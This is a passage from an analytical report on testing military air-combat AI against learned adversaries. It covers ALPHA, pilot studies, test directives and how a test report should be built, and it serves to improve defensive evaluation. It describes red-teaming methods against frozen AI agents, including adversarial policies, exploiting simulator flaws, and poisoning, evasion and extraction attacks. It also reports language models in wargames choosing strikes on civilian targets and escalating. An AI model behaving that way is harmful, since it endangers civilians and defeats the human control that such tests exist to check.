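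In the main scenario in 2016, ALPHA flew four red fighters against two blue ones that started 54 nautical miles away. The aircraft performed identically, but blue had longer-range missiles, twice as many per aircraft, and the support of a radar plane. ALPHA had to rely on its own aircraft's noisy sensors and was not told in advance how many enemies it faced. Its training score fell whenever one of its aircraft was in danger, even if the aircraft was not hit. It could also adapt during a mission by changing the range at which it fired if blue kept dodging its missiles.

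One of ALPHA's tactics looks like deception but works more by force than by trickery. A red fighter on one flank fires a missile that will probably miss but would hit if blue ignored it. Blue therefore has to turn away, towards a second red fighter on the other flank, which shoots to kill. It is also unclear whether ALPHA discovered this tactic, because the developers had built in lessons from expert pilots.

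Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel who had taught enemy tactics to fighter crews, took manual control of the blue side. He easily beat the older controller but lost every time to the mature version of ALPHA, without scoring a kill. He called it "the most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI" he had seen.

The change in Lee's results is good evidence that ALPHA was a much harder opponent than the script it replaced. The verdict on its credibility is weaker evidence, because Lee co-wrote the paper and had helped develop ALPHA's tactics. Ernest and Cohen don't say how many fights there were. They write that the interface for human players, which Lee presumably used, gave only a "modest, but reasonable" amount of control over the two blue aircraft. Two pilots in proper cockpits might have done better. AVweb's *Artificial Intelligence Outflies A Fighter Pilot* reported that further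 tests against trained pilots, with more realistic models of flight and sensors, were still to come.

The developers worried that people would try to confuse ALPHA with strange or even suicidal manoeuvres that its training opponents had never flown. They let colleagues fly against it and adjusted it afterwards. In WVXU's *UC grad beats Air Force simulated sparring match*, Nicholas Ernest called ALPHA "just a very high-tech controller for a very specific problem" and did not claim that it had aims of its own.

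### A blind comparison with Dutch pilots

The most careful comparison is in *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), which took four sets of enemy behaviour that professionals had written for training simulators and generated a learned counterpart to each. Sixteen serving Dutch F-16 pilots, in teams of four, then fought four red aircraft at a time beyond visual range, without knowing which kind of enemy they faced. Five weapons instructors watched recordings of the fights and rated red's behaviour from 1 to 5 on nine statements. The table shows the average ratings for six of the statements.

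| Statement about red | Written by professionals | Learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came close enough to matter | 3.18 | 3.92 | Learned higher |
| Reacted to the reach of blue's weapons | 2.75 | 3.33 | Learned higher |
| Threatened blue when blue fired | 2.26 | 2.71 | Undecided |
| Behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | Equivalent |
| Moved realistically | 3.82 | 3.70 | Equivalent |
| Tested blue's skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | Equivalent |

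Ratings on the other three statements were also statistically equivalent. The standard for equivalence was loose, though, because it allowed the true averages to differ by as much as 0.6 to 0.9 points, depending on the statement. The tests also treated all the ratings as independent, although each instructor supplied about ten of them.

The learned enemies were likely to resemble those written by professionals, because the learning method started from the professionals' work. It broke that work into rules, added small variations such as a left turn in place of a right one, and kept the rules that won most often over 80 simulated fights. A neural network that starts from random weights does not build on professionals' work in this way.

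The study compared the learned enemy only with a scripted one, so its results can't show whether either resembled a person. Both scored slightly below the middle of the intelligence scale. A third set of fights, with pilots secretly flying the red aircraft, would have shown how high a human enemy scores.

Toubman also removed some behaviour before the pilots saw it. In early trials, a red aircraft attacking one blue fighter while under attack from another would waver between continuing its attack and defending itself. Toubman thought this might be quite effective in automated fights, but called it "very unhumanlike" and changed the learning method to prevent it. That makes sense for a training simulator, but a red team should have kept the behaviour and tested whether blue could cope with it.

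Expert reviewers may filter out surprises in the same way. One instructor found several learned manoeuvres interesting for training but unrealistic, because they seemed to bring no direct advantage. The Brazilian pilots who approved of learned agents did so because they recognised the tactics. Such reviews are a good check for nonsense, but they favour an enemy that fights as the reviewers would.

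### Opponents that hold back

Developers built three versions of a pair of red fighters for the US Air Force and ran them against blue aircraft that followed simple scripts. A version with six hand-picked rules had the best ratio of kills to losses. A learned version, which chose from those six rules and seven others, did almost as well after 60 practice runs. Experts had time to review only the third version, a more elaborate hand-built one, so they never judged the realism of the learned fighters. The developers also switched off learning for the test, so it didn't measure adaptation.

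The Air Force Research Laboratory then gave Aptima a four-year contract to build an "automated librarian" that sorts AI pilots and matches them with trainees, according to Nextgov's *Inside the Air Force Training Program* (2021). The system picks the next opponent from the trainee's results as they come in, so the opposition adapts between fights for the trainee's benefit. Aptima's *System to smartly match AI adversaries to pilot trainees* explains that an enemy that repeatedly overwhelms a novice is usually ineffective for training.

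An augmented-reality fight showed the same restraint. Dan Robinson, a former Royal Air Force pilot who runs Red Six, flew a real aircraft over California while his visor displayed a simulated Chinese J-20 stealth fighter, which the company EpiSci controlled with a mixture of learned behaviour and rules. According to The Batch's *Phantom Menace*, the test confirmed that the agent could run on the aircraft's own computer, react to Robinson's tactics and errors, and keep to behaviour useful for training beginners. "It wasn't kill-at-any-cost," said Chris Gentile of EpiSci. The account gives no score and no evidence that the J-20 flew as a Chinese pilot would.

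ITEC's *Advancing air combat training, innovations in virtual simulation and red agent development* (2025) announced successful tests of red agents against human-controlled aircraft, but didn't give results or say who judged the tests.

Training opponents of this kind are designed to let the blue system win some of the time, so beating one is weaker evidence of the blue system's ability than beating an unrestricted opponent. Before reusing a training opponent in a red team, a tester would have to remove the limits that let the blue system win and retrain the opponent.

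### Chinese reports of pilots training against AI

In June 2021 the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, described an AI opponent that seemed to learn between fights. According to The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights*, the pilot Fang Guoyu found the AI easy to beat at first. Later Fang won by a small margin with a carefully planned tactic, and in the next session the AI used that tactic to defeat Fang. According to Janes's summary of the same story, Fang eventually could not beat the AI at all.

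If the story is accurate, the opponent had an ability that a frozen red lacks. But the story comes from state media and doesn't include a count of the fights or a description of the simulator. The AI may have retrained on recordings of the earlier session, or engineers may have added Fang's tactic by hand.

According to *PLA Air Force marks 76th anniversary with more advanced, intelligent equipment* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, another brigade's system "absorbs the strengths of all pilots" in the unit. Ma Xiao, an experienced pilot, said that the system was very aggressive and never made mistakes. An opponent that learns from a brigade's pilots will tend to fight like them. That makes it demanding to train against, but the brigade's real enemies have different habits and aircraft.

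In August 2026, the Chinese military's news site, 中国军网, reported on an exercise in which people still played the enemy. *空中对抗，飞来“数字战机”* describes four real fighters facing four "digital fighters" that pilots flew from simulators on the ground. The simulator pilots surprised the other side with several new tactics. *PLA Air Force pilots fly virtual fighters, join real-world counterparts in training* (Liang, 2026) quotes a Chinese analyst who said that AI could fly such virtual aircraft too.

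### Reading an opponent during play

A policy with a frozen network can still adapt if its input includes a record of the opponent's actions, because its choices change as the record grows. Predicting an opponent's behaviour from its past actions is called *opponent modelling*, and Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, shows why it is useful.

Each of two players puts in one chip and receives a jack, queen or king. Suppose a player holds the queen and the opponent opens by betting another chip. Folding loses one chip, while calling wins or loses two. A cautious opponent bets only with the king, so the player should fold. A reckless opponent bets with any card, so it is as likely to hold the jack as the king, and calling breaks even on average. An equilibrium player calls a third of the time against either opponent. That loses an average of 1.33 chips to the cautious opponent, where always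 folding would lose 1, and 0.67 to the reckless one, where always calling would lose 0.

Earlier hands are evidence of which opponent is playing. The reckless one always opens with a bet, and the cautious one does so a third of the time. If both were equally likely at the start, then after three opening bets in a row, the reckless one is 27 times as likely as the cautious one.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent to make such inferences without specifying which statistics to collect. One part of its network summarises each past hand, and another processes the summaries in order. The agent trained with PPO against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider range of old versions, and handmade weak players, such as a "maniac" that nearly always raises. Murgoci and colleagues then ran the same trained agent with and without its record of past hands, in Kuhn poker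 and in Leduc, a game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The table gives its average winnings per hand, in units of the standard bet.

| Opponents | With the record | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, weak players from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new weak players | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, weak players from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, new weak players | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc, the agent did as well against unfamiliar weak players as against familiar ones, so it had learned more than how to beat particular opponents. A baseline agent with no access to past hands won about 0.5 per hand, so the drop in winnings when past hands were hidden is unlikely to have come merely from removing an input the network had been trained with. The agent came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player, so learning to exploit weak players had not made it much weaker against a strong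 one.

None of the weak players responded to what the agent did. A thinking enemy might play badly on purpose for twenty hands to mislead the agent, then raise the stakes. Murgoci and colleagues included adaptive old versions of the agent in training, but they didn't measure how it performs against an opponent that adapts to it.

For a red team, opponent modelling adds little against a single frozen blue, because training has already fitted red to that blue's behaviour. It could matter when red may face any of several blue policies, or when blue's software has just changed. But red would have far less evidence about its opponent than a poker player gets from hundreds of hands. One of ALPHA's fighters, for example, would use a quarter of its missiles by firing once to see which way blue turns.

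### Language models as red commanders

Language models could supply a different part of a thinking enemy, because a tester can describe the enemy's aims to them in words. In November 2025 the US Air Force asked industry for wargames in which AI agents represent "every entity". A year later Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, said that it planned to use the same AI tools for red as for blue. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Niewood suggested building "personas" of commanders and operators, and warned that adversaries may think differently from Americans. No results from these plans are public.

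In *WGSR-Bench* (June 2025), an agent based on a language model played 16 wargame scenarios from both sides against demonstration opponents. Its average win rate ranged from 5 to 65 per cent by scenario. It won about 63 per cent of its games against the blue opponents and 19 per cent against the red ones, so the scenarios probably favoured one side. A learned red that won 63 per cent of its games from the stronger side would not be much of a threat, though newer models may do much better.

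A language model playing the enemy may not behave like the enemy it represents. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put several language models in command in a simulated conflict. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. If two models given the same role differ nearly fourfold, a red commander's willingness to strike civilians may depend more on which company trained the model than on which country it is supposed to represent. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies some promise in using such models in simulations under human supervision, but warns of poor reasoning and a tendency to escalate.

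None of these projects used a language model to look for weaknesses in a frozen combat agent. One sensible approach would be to have the model propose aims and plans that the designers had not considered, then use reinforcement learning to train a red policy to carry out each one.

### Does red need to resemble a person?

There is a good mathematical argument that it doesn't. Let h(π, β) be the harm that blue's side suffers when red flies policy π against the frozen blue policy β. Whatever policy π_E a real enemy would fly, provided that red could fly it too,

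h(π_E, β) ≤ max_π h(π, β).

If the most harmful policy available to red can't do serious damage, no human enemy can either, whatever that enemy's purposes, fears or doctrine. People who take this view can use a learned opponent to search for the worst case, and they have reason to dislike any rule that makes it more human, since every such rule removes policies from the search.

The Go experiments support them up to a point. The attacker that beat KataGo did not play like a strong human, yet a person learned its trap and used it. But the inequality protects blue only if training finds the maximum, and trained attackers often stop far short of it. A person may then find an attack that red missed, as people did against the Street Fighter agents. Banger also lasted longer against Heron's agent after changing tactics.

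The argument also holds only if h includes everything blue's side can lose. Suppose an enemy sends eight cheap drones to use up a blue fighter's eight missiles, then attacks with a fighter of its own. If the test ends when the last drone falls, blue has won eight to nil. A red agent trained to shoot blue down in that test would not learn this plan, because its reward doesn't count the missiles blue has used.

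Critics of learned opponents point to omissions like this one. They argue that an enemy's choices depend on purposes and knowledge that the reward and the simulator leave out. For example, a commander who learns that blue wins every duel will stop offering duels. Critics therefore consider passing the test weak evidence of how blue would perform in war.

This is a strong objection to relying on the result when blue passes, but a much weaker one when blue fails. If red beats blue with realistic physics, sensors and weapons, blue has a weakness, whatever red's reasons for attacking it. The objection also applies to people in simulators. ALPHA's missions had no ground targets, so Lee couldn't have bombed its airfield either, but he could have told the designers to add one. After such a change, a learned opponent can search the new problem, much as EURISKO did when the organisers of its wargame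 changed the rules.

Resemblance to human pilots still matters when developers have more weaknesses than they have time to fix, because they need to know which ones an enemy is likely to use. Asking experts whether red's tactic looks human is a poor guide, for the reasons the Dutch and Brazilian reviews suggest. A better test is to show pilots recordings of red's wins and see whether they can repeat them against the same frozen blue. The Go researchers' expert found some of their attacks far easier to copy than others. None of the experiments with pilots included this test.

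## What test rules and defence programmes require of a simulated enemy

Since 2012, Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, has required autonomous weapons to work against enemies who adapt to them. How testers should meet this requirement is much less settled, especially when the weapon's software was trained by reinforcement learning.

### The clause on adaptive adversaries

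Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), testing and training must provide enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version stopped after "adaptive adversaries". Scharre (2023) points out that the new text also replaces "ensure" with the softer "provide sufficient confidence".

The added words about countermeasures strengthen the case for learned opponents. A countermeasure is a response to a particular weapon, so a threat script written before the weapon existed can't contain one. Training red against a frozen blue is one way to search for them. But "realistic and practicable" rules out wins that depend on perfect information or a flaw in the missile model.

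The clause doesn't specify who or what must play the adversary, so it could be a human pilot or an analyst who rewrites red's script after every defeat. A learned red that is frozen before the test has adapted to blue beforehand but can't adapt during the test. The clause also sets no number of fights or maximum loss rate, so testers have to decide how much confidence is enough.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The president signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, so the update was due by 3 September. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still treated the update as yet to come. As of early December 2026, no updated directive appears to be public, so the 2023 clause is the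 latest known version.

Congress may put a similar clause into law. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a defence bill the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would make the department's operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The text Liang quotes doesn't mention countermeasures, so it is closer to the 2012 directive on that point. The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It was uncertain whether the bill would pass, and the department's budget request would have cut the test office's funding by two-thirds.

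### Who approves a simulated enemy

Before testers can use a simulation as evidence in an official US test, it must go through *verification, validation and accreditation*. Verification checks that the programmers built what the specification describes. Validation checks that the simulation matches reality closely enough for its purpose. Accreditation is an official decision to accept it for a particular use.

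An engineer verifies a missile model by checking that the code calculates drag with the specified formula, and validates it by comparing simulated flights with real firings. If no real firing covered a target's hard turn at the last moment, an official might accredit the model for estimating the missile's range, but not for judging whether such a turn defeats the missile.

The military's operational test agencies accredit simulations for operational tests. Under guidance from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an agency must make its own assessment and get DOT&E's agreement to the accreditation plan before carrying it out. That guidance appears to predate *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), which now governs accreditation for operational and live-fire tests, so the details may have changed. The Department of Defense's general instruction on simulations, 5000.61, makes DOT&E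 responsible for verification and validation policy in these tests and gives the Defense Intelligence Agency a role.

This process suits a threat script, because a reviewer can trace each rule to doctrine or intelligence. A learned opponent's aircraft and missiles can come from the same intelligence, but its tactics come from training. If the opponent turns away at 40 kilometres, a reviewer has no report or manual to check whether the real enemy does that.

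Retraining makes approval even harder, because each new blue requires a new red, and the same training procedure can produce a different red each time. The X-62A engineers retrained their agents daily, and no official could examine and approve a new opponent at that rate.

A reviewer can't read a neural network the way an expert reads a behaviour tree. The reviewer has to watch it fly, and can't be sure how it will act in situations nobody has tried.

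Because DOT&E ties accreditation to a specific intended use, one solution is to seek accreditation for finding blue's weaknesses rather than for representing a particular enemy. The tester could ask the official to approve the simulator, the limits on red's equipment and actions, and the training procedure. Red's tactics would then need no intelligence source, provided that a real enemy could carry them out.

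A simulator used with a learned opponent would need stricter validation than usual. Real firings and flights mostly cover ordinary conditions, while a learned opponent may exploit conditions in the simulation that nobody has compared with reality. DOT&E advises testers to validate the whole simulation as well as its parts, which matters because two models that are each sound can still create an exploit when combined, for example if the program checks the distance between a missile and its target too rarely.

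### Rules that leave out reinforcement learning

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's main manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, sets detailed procedures for operational and live-fire tests. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature. The manual therefore covers a drone's camera software that learned from labelled pictures of tanks, but not a dogfighting agent trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. If that agent controls a weapon, Directive 3000.09 still requires its developers to show that it can withstand an adaptive enemy, but the manual contains no procedure for doing so.

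Even so, several of the manual's rules would work well for learned agents. One concerns the *independent test dataset*, which testers keep from the developers and which shares no examples with the training data. It must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples, and testers may add to it over time. A held-out attacker serves the same purpose for a combat agent.

Testers are also to seek contract terms that give them access to the developer's models, including the network's design and trained parameters. That access would let them train white-box attackers, which needed far less practice in simulated football than black-box attackers trained without it.

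Live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is, must include "counter-AI techniques". The manual names four:

- *poisoning*, or tampering with the data a system learns from;
- *interrogation*, or querying a system to obtain information;
- *evasion*, or deceiving it into producing wrong results;
- *extraction*, or using AI techniques to retrieve specific information from data.

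Of the four techniques, evasion is the closest to an adversarial policy. The simulated humanoid that won by lying on the floor arguably counts as evasion, because its posture made the runner move badly. A red aircraft that wins by flying better does not deceive blue, so a test could include all four techniques and still leave out a capable opponent.

The manual also tells testers who validate an environment with both live and simulated elements to focus on how faithfully it represents the US system and its surroundings. That instruction doesn't mention the enemy. But an accurate model of blue can still produce a misleading result if red's missile is modelled incorrectly.

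Guidance for developmental testing, which engineers and government testers carry out while a system is still in development, has a wider scope. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers autonomous systems based on machine learning and on complex rules, and doesn't list reinforcement learning among its exclusions. Its methods include adversarial testing, domain randomisation, and automated searches for unusual results and the boundaries of safe behaviour. For systems already in service, it recommends dedicated red teams that try to exploit weaknesses or cause failures. But the guidebook is "not a directive", so a programme manager can decline to follow any of these recommendations.

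Two other guidebooks from the same year, both from the Department of Defense, support this work. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI more broadly, and the *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) covers building and accrediting simulations.

Comparisons of British and NATO policy with American policy usually concern human control, not the enemy used in tests. The Cove, an Australian Army website, sums up the British position in Joint Service Publication 936 as "appropriate human oversight" and quotes NATO's principles on judgement, care and human responsibility. A weapon could meet these standards after tests against a target that flies straight and level. NATO's 2021 principles also include reliability, which commits members to testing safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life. The American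 clause is more specific because it states what kind of enemy the system has to face.

### Plans and reported results

NSPM-11 also orders work that could eventually fill the gap in test procedures. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, or until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI in national security. Two senior officials were to review the methods before any publication, and some may stay classified. The White House also asked for a plan that should include an AI test range, if money is available. These orders and plans are not evidence that anyone has tested an agent against a learned opponent.

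The memorandum's definition of robustness is a poor guide for such a test. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including some the designers didn't intend. A blue agent could meet that definition under thousands of random conditions and still lose to an enemy that seeks out the one situation it handles badly. The memorandum also suggests "joint AI red-team exercises", but these are meant to help companies protect their AI from theft and copying.

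DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems in operational exercises. Planned methods include poisoned data, model theft, and patterned patches that mislead a camera's software. These are aims rather than results. Even if such attacks succeed, they may reveal little about whether another aircraft can outmanoeuvre a combat agent. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme trains agents for air combat, but has published no result against an opponent trained to beat them.

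The guidebook on autonomous systems reports one result, from a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas. Before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a team of experts mapped who or what controlled each part of the system. They looked for commands that could cause harm if given at the wrong time, omitted or held too long. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory safety processes, yet the experts found another 50 safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. The issues included inadequate limits for keeping the aircraft in safe flight and some ambiguous handovers between human and machine.

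That study used no learned opponent, but it sets a useful standard for one. A red team that rediscovers an ambiguous handover after weeks of training adds little to what a group of experts could find on paper.

### What a test report would have to state

An official can judge very little about a learned opponent from a win rate alone. The table lists five more entries that a test report would need, with invented examples for a test of evenly matched duels.

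| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Access to the system under test | Unlimited practice fights against frozen blue; no access to its network; red locates blue only by simulated radar |
| Training budget | 200 million steps per attacker, a tenth of blue's training; win rates still rising at the end |
| Limits on red's actions | Fuel, turning and missile range from a named intelligence estimate; no flight below 1,000 feet |
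| Independent attackers | Ten, with different starting networks and random seeds; results given for all ten |
| Triage of wins | Best attacker won 700 of 1,000 fights: 400 through a simulator error, 250 through a fault in blue, 50 unexplained |

The entry on access lets a reader judge whether an enemy could repeat the attack. The limits on red are the tester's definition of the directive's phrase "realistic and practicable". They should include red's reward, especially the penalty for being shot down.

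The training budget matters most when red fails. A report should show each attacker's win rate throughout training, not just at the end. Until late in its training, the strongest attack on KataGo looked hopeless against versions that used search, so even a flat win rate is only weak reassurance.

The number of attackers matters for a similar reason. Suppose that each training run has an independent chance q of producing a red that beats blue. The chance that k runs all fail is

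(1 − q)ᵏ.

If all ten attackers fail, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the next training run of the same kind has at most a 26 per cent chance of success, because at that rate ten runs would all fail only 5 per cent of the time. After three failures the limit is 63 per cent, and flying more fights with the same three attackers wouldn't lower it. These limits apply only to attackers trained by the same method with the same budget.

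Triage is harder to reduce to a number. In the table's example, red won 70 per cent of the duels. If the tester sets aside the 400 wins that used a simulator error, red won 300 of the other 600, or half, and blue looks sound. Neither figure is a fair measure of blue, because red learned to rely on the error and might otherwise have spent its training exploiting blue's real fault. The tester has to correct the simulator, train red again and report the new win rate. Meanwhile, the developers can repair the fault in blue that gave red 250 of its wins.

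The report should also identify the exact versions of red, blue and the simulator, and the tester should keep copies of all three so that another team can replay the fights. Much of this material would be classified, as the scores of the 2023 dogfights are, but the department could publish the number of attackers and their training budgets without revealing how they won.
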